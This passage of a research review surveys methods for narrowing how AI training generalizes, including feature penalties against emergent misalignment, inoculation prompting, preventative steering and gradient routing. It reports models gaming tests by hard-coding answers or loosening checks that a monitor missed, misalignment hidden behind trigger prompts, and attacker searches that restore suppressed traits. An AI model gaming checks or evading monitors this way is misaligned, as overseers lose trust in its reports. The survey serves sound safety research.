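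The increase in incoherence was avoidable. The penalty acts on layer 20 and can't directly affect later layers, which may adapt to bypass it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its normal level.

Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad advice about health, careers, law, education and cars. At λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, but it raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the trained task by about 4% in relative terms. A developer might therefore need to find the features only once for each model. The method also worked on two smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families, after a new search for features in each.

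These results are good evidence that a penalty on internal structure can narrow generalization. The general test had only 29 prompts, but the researchers repeated the main experiment with three random seeds and used two language models as judges. BLOCK-EM also gave a better balance between preventing misalignment and learning the task than a KL penalty did.

### The return of misalignment

The main experiments used a single epoch, or one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so a developer who watched only the penalty would not have noticed the change.

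This result very closely matches the objection's prediction. The model scored low on the measure and continued to learn the task, but broad misalignment returned. In the two-parameter example, the function also seems suppressed for a time before another carrier restores it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, one of which was that the features had changed meaning during longer training, so the penalty no longer acted on its intended targets. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations accurately, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because individual features could change roles while the overall reconstruction stays good.

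Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so its return did not require those later layers to learn to produce it without the blocked features.

The researchers favour the explanation that the 20 features did not cover every direction in layer 20 that can carry misalignment. To test this, they ran the misaligned model alongside the original and, as each word was generated, replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original's. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers, although the misaligned model's later layers were unchanged. The signal must therefore have been present by layer 20, in a form the penalty did not cover.

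They also repeated the whole search on this model and found 20 new features in the same layer. On average, the new features had about 60% as much effect on misalignment as the original ones. Penalising a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower during longer training. Some of that improvement may come from the size of the set, since larger sets generally reduced misalignment more. A comparison with 100 features from the original search alone would show how much the new ones contributed.

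Penalising a larger set of features tended to weaken the behaviour that the model was supposed to learn, and a strong penalty on a large set could make training unstable. A developer who keeps adding features to the penalty may eventually include every feature that carries a trait, but will probably also restrict more of what the model needs for its task.

Ordinary questions still revealed the misalignment, and the same search method found new features that carried it. But that search starts from a model already known to be misaligned. If the new misalignment had appeared only on questions the developer didn't ask, the developer would have had no reason to search again.

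### Ordinary fine-tuning can restore a behaviour by another route

A behaviour can also return through a different internal mechanism when training includes no penalty. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied refusal, a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They edited the parameters of five models (3 to 14 billion parameters each) so that the models wrote less or nothing to their activations along an internal direction for refusal. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

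Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a general set of instructions and answers, in which only about 0.1% of the examples contained refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, but training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average. Training was free to restore the original parameters, but it restored most of the behaviour without doing so. They suggest that the models may have used other circuits they already had.

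Refusal came back only when training rewarded it strongly enough. After reinforcement learning on different data that favoured refusal much more weakly, the refusal rate was still only 7%. A second edit made answers shorter. Few training examples directly opposed this change, and on average 73% of the effect survived the same kind of fine-tuning, although it disappeared almost entirely in one model.

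This supports premise 3 but also qualifies it. A small amount of training pressure can rebuild a behaviour by another route, but only if the pressure favours that behaviour. Training on narrow bad advice seems to favour broad misalignment, since the broad solution fits that data more efficiently. Training on a varied task would favour a planner that helps with the task for as long as training continued.

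### Removing a concept during training

Some methods remove a feature during training instead of penalising it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) identifies directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. It removes the activations' components along those directions at every training step, so the model has to learn its task without them. In the two-parameter example, this amounts to holding w₁ at zero, but training can still raise w₂ if another carrier is available.

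*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a closely related experiment that eliminated emergent misalignment but had a serious drawback. Nadaf started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning and gave it identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations showed how the model represented the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains.

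Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The concept therefore matters for how misalignment forms. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on (its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0).

The method therefore removed the narrow behaviour along with the broad one. This resembles the single-carrier case, in which suppressing a feature also suppresses the function. Nadaf warns that the two measurements are not independent, because both come from the same alignment score. Reckless advice in one field may also be part of the reckless character that the directions represent. BLOCK-EM preserved the narrow behaviour, perhaps because it only limited changes in selected features of one layer, though its models and training data also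 differed.

The timing and place of the intervention made a large difference. Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned reduced its misalignment by only 36%, which suggests that other parts of the finished model may also have carried the misalignment. Nadaf also prevented certain parameter updates from writing along the directions, without intervening on the activations. This barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it.

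Nadaf tested a more targeted restriction on the parameters, using several misaligned models to find the part of the parameter space where their changes were concentrated and then preventing fine-tuning from making changes there. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but it also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character when asked.

Pushing a model away from a trait during training can increase the trait. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the subtraction. In the two-parameter example, if the developer subtracts 0.5 from the output during training, the parameters learn to add up to 1.5, and the output is too high once the subtraction stops. The experiment ran each condition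 once, on one 7-billion-parameter model, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Narrowing everything or only the unwanted trait

Many of these experiments train a model on a narrow bad behaviour and count it as a success if the behaviour does not spread, so a method that prevents all generalization would do well. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and argues that developers rarely want to limit generalization indiscriminately.

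They therefore used training data with two traits that both tend to generalize, and tried to keep one while suppressing the other. For example, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French on every subject without becoming misaligned. They compared several methods, including concept ablation fine-tuning, in nine such experiments with models from five families.

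On average, concept ablation fine-tuning and a KL penalty both gave a worse balance between the two traits than the best methods. The results varied a lot between experiments, and the confidence intervals were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Riché and colleagues did not include BLOCK-EM. Its penalty affects only 20 features, which is some reason to expect wanted generalization to survive, but the published tests measure only whether the model still performs the narrow task.

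One of the nine experiments involved an unwanted ability instead of an unwanted trait. The training answers were in French, but encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to learn French without learning to write in the cipher. Their method, which temporarily adds a component already trained on the unwanted ability, largely achieved this. Across this experiment and two others where prompts could not reliably produce the behaviour, concept ablation fine-tuning did only slightly better than one of the weakest methods. This limited evidence gives little support to the idea that removing an internal concept is a good way to keep a model from acquiring a new ability.

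### No direct test on planners

These experiments all target traits, shortcuts or simple abilities, not planners. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have penalised a network's representation of a plan or goal during training and then measured how broadly the network generalizes. The existing results therefore apply to penalties on agent-like structure only by analogy.

The analogy is weaker for planners in two ways. First, a background or a persona can often be captured by a few directions in one layer, while planning is a process that may involve many layers and several passes through the network. Second, the unwanted features in these experiments were unnecessary for the task, at least in principle. The bird classifier could use the bird instead of the background, and a model can give bad financial advice without recommending crimes. On varied tasks, a planner may be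 the main reason that the network performs well. In that case, penalising it would leave a larger task error, which would push training harder towards any other structure that could do the planning.

The closest experiment to selecting against planning tested whether language models prepare for later words. A model can reuse intermediate results from one word when it processes later words, so ordinary training rewards it for computing things that will be useful only later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) removed that reward through "myopic" training, in which an error on a later word could not change how the model learned to process earlier words.

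The effect of myopic training depended on whether the task required preparation. In an artificial task, a small network sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum. Ordinary training taught it to compute the function for each number in advance. In one version of the task, its error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, which removes the incentive to prepare. Always answering zero gave an error of 1.26.

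Myopic training worsened predictions much less on ordinary text. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A network that could not use earlier words had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues think that what helps a model predict the next word often happens to help with later words too. However, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

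Myopic training has an advantage over a structural penalty because it removes a reason to prepare for later words. A penalty on measured preparation could instead train the network to lower the measurement while still preparing. But preparing for the next few words is a very limited kind of planning. Wu and colleagues measured loss and benchmark performance, and did not test whether the models generalized less broadly.

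The Sokoban networks would allow a more direct experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues have identified the memory channels that hold the DRC's routes, and a penalty during training could target those channels. Researchers could then test the network on new levels, including levels with extra boxes, to see whether it generalised more narrowly. They could also train new probes on its later moves to look for re-encoded routes.

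Planning can also be tested through behaviour, regardless of where the network represents its routes. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels that their agent never solved when it had to move immediately, but mostly solved with extra time to think. Adding parts of a plan directly to its activations had a similar effect to extra time. If a penalised network still solved many more of these levels with extra time, that would suggest it was still planning, even if the score for its original route channels had fallen to zero.

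## Limiting breadth without penalising structure

Developers can select for narrowness directly and leave internal structure alone. A KL penalty on other fields did this for a model trained on bad medical advice, and training only a network's later layers reduced how far dangerous advice spread. Other methods change the task, the objective, the training data or the parameters that learn from each example. None of these methods trains against a measure of agent-like structure, so gradient descent cannot lower such a score by disguising a planner. They can still leave a model broad, and some hide the breadth.

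### Narrow tasks and separate services

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that many AI services, each built for a bounded task, could together provide the abilities people expect from one general system. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this approach might remain competitive while making mesa-optimizers less likely, since a system with a narrow job gains little from search.

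Their model of search and tuning gives a rough estimate of how much more training narrow systems need. In the earlier example, a system that faced 40 kinds of situation and had 1,000 bits of training reached 35 bits per situation, 20 of them from search. Suppose a developer instead trains 40 separate services with 25 bits each. Search then adds only a quarter of a bit, so each service reaches 25.25 bits. Matching the general system would take 34.75 bits of training per service, or 1,390 in total, which is 39% more. With 60 kinds of situation, the increase is nearly 90%.

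A narrow task doesn't guarantee a narrow solution. As the maze example showed, pressure for short descriptions can produce a general path-finder from a single maze. Developers also often build narrow services by fine-tuning a general language model, which already has broad abilities. Emergent misalignment comes from this kind of narrow training on a general model.

Connecting services can also create an agent. A service that predicts the effects of actions, one that proposes plans and one that scores outcomes would together meet all three parts of Altair's definition. But developers would write the connections and could log everything that passed through them, so this agent would be much easier to find than one spread across a network's activations.

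### Objectives limited to immediate outcomes

Developers can also limit how far into the future the training objective extends. In reinforcement learning, the usual objective is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 point now, and another earns nothing now but 10 points two steps later. The second action is worth 10γ², so training favours it only if γ is above about 0.32. At γ = 0, multi-step plans earn nothing extra, and by the theorem on immediate outcomes the agent may not even need a world model.

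The drawback of training an agent on immediate reward alone is that many useful tasks produce value only at the end. In Sokoban, such an agent would push a box onto the nearest target even if that made the level unsolvable. Programming and research also require many steps that have no value until later ones succeed.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a compromise in *MONA* (2025). Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future, and later events don't change that score. In one test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, because these made the later reward easier to get. MONA avoided this because the later reward didn't affect how the model learned to write tests. But the model can learn only the long-term strategies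 that the overseer recognises as good in advance.

A short horizon removes one pressure to learn planning, but others may remain. Ratings from a far-sighted overseer might teach planning, much as imitating a tree search may have taught the chess network Leela to look ahead. The objection to structural penalties therefore partly applies here too. Training could still produce a broad planner, though nothing would push the planner into an unfamiliar form.

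### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from examples that contain an unwanted trait. Developers add an instruction asking for the trait during fine-tuning, and leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model also used Spanish and capitals when answering questions on other subjects. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples in the same way greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, including one that contained only unusual tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained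 on.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. If a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, its loss on that answer is 4.6. When the instruction raises the probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22, so there is much less pressure to change the model in general. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that a similar-looking instruction had no such effect when it didn't mention the unwanted behaviour. They also trained a model to associate the name Bob with Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice and capital letters gave a weaker result.

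In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how inoculation affects useful skills. In one of their four settings, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. After fine-tuning with two of the four inoculation instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than before.

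However, the method can depend on small differences in wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that longer training weakens the protection, and two of their six models became more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

Developers already use inoculation prompting in large models. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, according to Riché and colleagues. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Results are weaker in small models. In the 7-billion-parameter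 model that Kaczér and colleagues tested, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by an average of about 42% across four data sets.

### Traits hidden behind triggers

An inoculated model may keep the trait and show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The model said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in the answer format of those 90 examples. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to almost zero in most runs, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the instruction back. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. The effect varied widely between runs, and after inoculation with a different prompt, only wording very close to that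 prompt still triggered the persona.

Adding good examples can hide misalignment too. After GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation, at most 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% with the Python-string prompt described earlier.

So the objection's conclusion can be true even without a structural penalty. Broad misalignment remains, and a developer who asks only ordinary questions will miss it. This happens here because the training data let the model learn a condition for the trait, such as a particular instruction or format. *Inoculation Midtraining*, which trains models to associate bad behaviour with a special quarantine token, has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a prompt about a sandbox raised the rate of out-of-domain misalignment from 17% to 27%,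 and one about a simulation raised it to 33%.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced the problem with a small set of clean examples. These were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them with varied prompts that did not ask for the trait, until they made up a quarter of training. Across six set-ups, this suppressed the unwanted trait more reliably than ordinary inoculation and preserved more of the wanted one. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one did much more harm than inoculating a clean one, so it is safer for developers to inoculate examples they are unsure about. The unwanted trait still returned when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

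Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type and that developers remove before release. They compared this with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues on one data set of reckless sports advice. Typing the English instruction made 32% of a Qwen model's answers misaligned after the earlier method, but only 0.1% after inoculation with the token. However, the token method failed against flattery and harassment, and the OLMo model lost part of the wanted trait.

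Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the trait rather than deleting it. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can search for a prompt that has a similar effect to the missing token. This search restored the trait almost fully in a Gemma model and about halfway in OLMo, but failed in Qwen. The protection is therefore less useful for models that anyone can download.

### Adapters and preventative steering

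Some unwanted abilities are hard to request in a prompt because the model doesn't have them yet. Inoculation adapters avoid this problem. Riché and colleagues first train a LoRA component on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and attach it while a second component learns the task. They discard the first component before using the model. A random component of the same size had almost no effect, so the benefit comes from what the first component has learned.

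This method left far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, and an automated search for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour found none that didn't also work on the original model. But the basic version weakened wanted traits more. Versions that adjust the strength of the component preserved more of these traits, but suppressed unwanted ones less and introduced some new triggers.

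*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced preventative steering, which adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The two-parameter example from the previous section shows why this can work. If the task calls for an output of 1 and the developer adds 1 from outside, the parameters can stay at zero, and the output falls to zero when the developer removes the addition.

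Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average but could seriously damage learning. The first two columns below come from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. The third comes from a 3-billion-parameter model that learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning and started at 66.3%.

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions | Mathematics accuracy |
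|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 90.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 38.3% |

Mathematics accuracy was 66.0% with a fifth of the steering strength, so the model still learned nothing. Steering may have failed here because, in reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own answers while the steering is active. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies the answers, and steering during fine-tuning did not reduce performance on either of the harmless tasks that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

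### Keeping knowledge out

Developers can keep a model from becoming competent in a field by removing that field from its training data, but it is difficult to decide what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. It removes over 8% of the training data. If those rates held across a billion documents, the filter would discard about 45 million harmless ones and still miss about 700,000 hazardous ones.

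Shilov and colleagues therefore confined knowledge of biology to parameters they could remove. They reserved a small part of each layer for it and trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could change all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

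This approach can tolerate labelling mistakes. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, probably because these already helped to predict it. On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same performance on other subjects, but it took about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

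The knowledge was also hard to restore. Bringing performance back to normal took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. After filtering, it took a similar amount, 85 to 92 million. Shilov and colleagues therefore seem to have largely removed the knowledge, whereas the objection implies that it would have moved elsewhere.

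Filtering a field out of the training data does not remove a model's ability to learn about it. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. Filtering also does little to remove skills that models learn from throughout the data. In Yudkowsky's example, deleting every document about blue cars would not stop a model from learning to drive them.

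Keeping two subjects apart in the training data might stop a model from applying a skill across them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small networks on distances and other relations between cities, without relating any city in the Americas to one elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate angles within each group. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs generalized well to angles that involved both groups. The separation explains only part of this, because 216 of 278 networks trained on mixed data also did badly. Still, copying the internal representation of a network trained on mixed data into one trained on separated data restored some generalization across groups, even though the fine-tuning data still kept the groups apart.

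### Confining a behaviour to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares using a penalty to using removable parameters, with the same faulty monitor for both. The model, Qwen3-8B, solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the test that checked its solution. It could cheat in three ways, but the monitor detected only one, substituting a test that always passes. Penalising flagged answers eliminated that cheat, but the model learned to remove constraints from the test instead, which it did undetected in about 26% of attempts.

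The researchers then left the reward unchanged and used flagged attempts to update only a set of added parameters, which they deleted after training. They also trained the rest of the model on programming problems where it could not cheat. All three kinds of cheating fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers instead trained the added parameters on every attempt, the cheating rate after deletion was about 22%.

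This result supports the objection's account of penalties, because the penalty favoured a cheat that the monitor missed. It also shows that developers can use an imperfect measure without training the model to evade it. Ward and colleagues used the monitor only to decide which parameters to update, so evading it earned no extra reward.

The method can reduce competence. In a programming test by Africa and Holmes, a Gemma model trained this way wrote correct code for 32.3% of problems, compared with 62.8% after inoculation with a new token. But when prompts asked for hard-coded answers, the model trained this way gave them only 2.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% after inoculation. Applying the method to planning would require examples in which planning was unwanted. If the model used the same planner for its ordinary work, deleting the planner would make that work worse too.

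### Predictors without goals

A more ambitious approach is to build a system that understands the world but doesn't pursue anything in it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

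Suppose one theory is 70% likely to be true and gives a drug a 90% chance of working, while a rival theory is 30% likely to be true and gives it a 20% chance. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. People could use such answers in research, or to block another AI system's action if the predicted chance of harm was too high.

Bengio and colleagues expect no agency to arise because the system outputs only probabilities, has no memory for developing a long-term plan, and is trained for accuracy regardless of how its answers affect the world. The data and the initial probabilities of the theories determine a single correct answer to each question, so a perfectly trained system couldn't change its answers to serve a goal of its own.

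That last argument is weaker for a real network, which only approximates the correct answers. Averaging over a huge number of theories is hard, so a network might learn to search for the important ones. Christiano's worry about systems that predict well only to serve a goal of their own also applies, as does Hubinger and colleagues' point that learning to predict people may teach a network to plan.

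Predictions can also change the world. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, which makes the forecast correct. Rewarding accuracy on such questions could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but developers then have fewer real outcomes to check the answers against.

Passive predictors may be less competitive than agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents will perform better because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Users who want something done will also prefer a system that does it.

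Scientist AI addresses unwanted goals but would not limit the spread of competence, since its world model is meant to be as broad as possible. Whether it prevents unwanted goals depends on how people use the predictor. A short program could query the predictor for the probability that each of 100 actions would achieve some goal, then carry out the most promising one. Together, the program and the predictor would have a world model, a planner and a goal, even if the predictor alone had only a world model.
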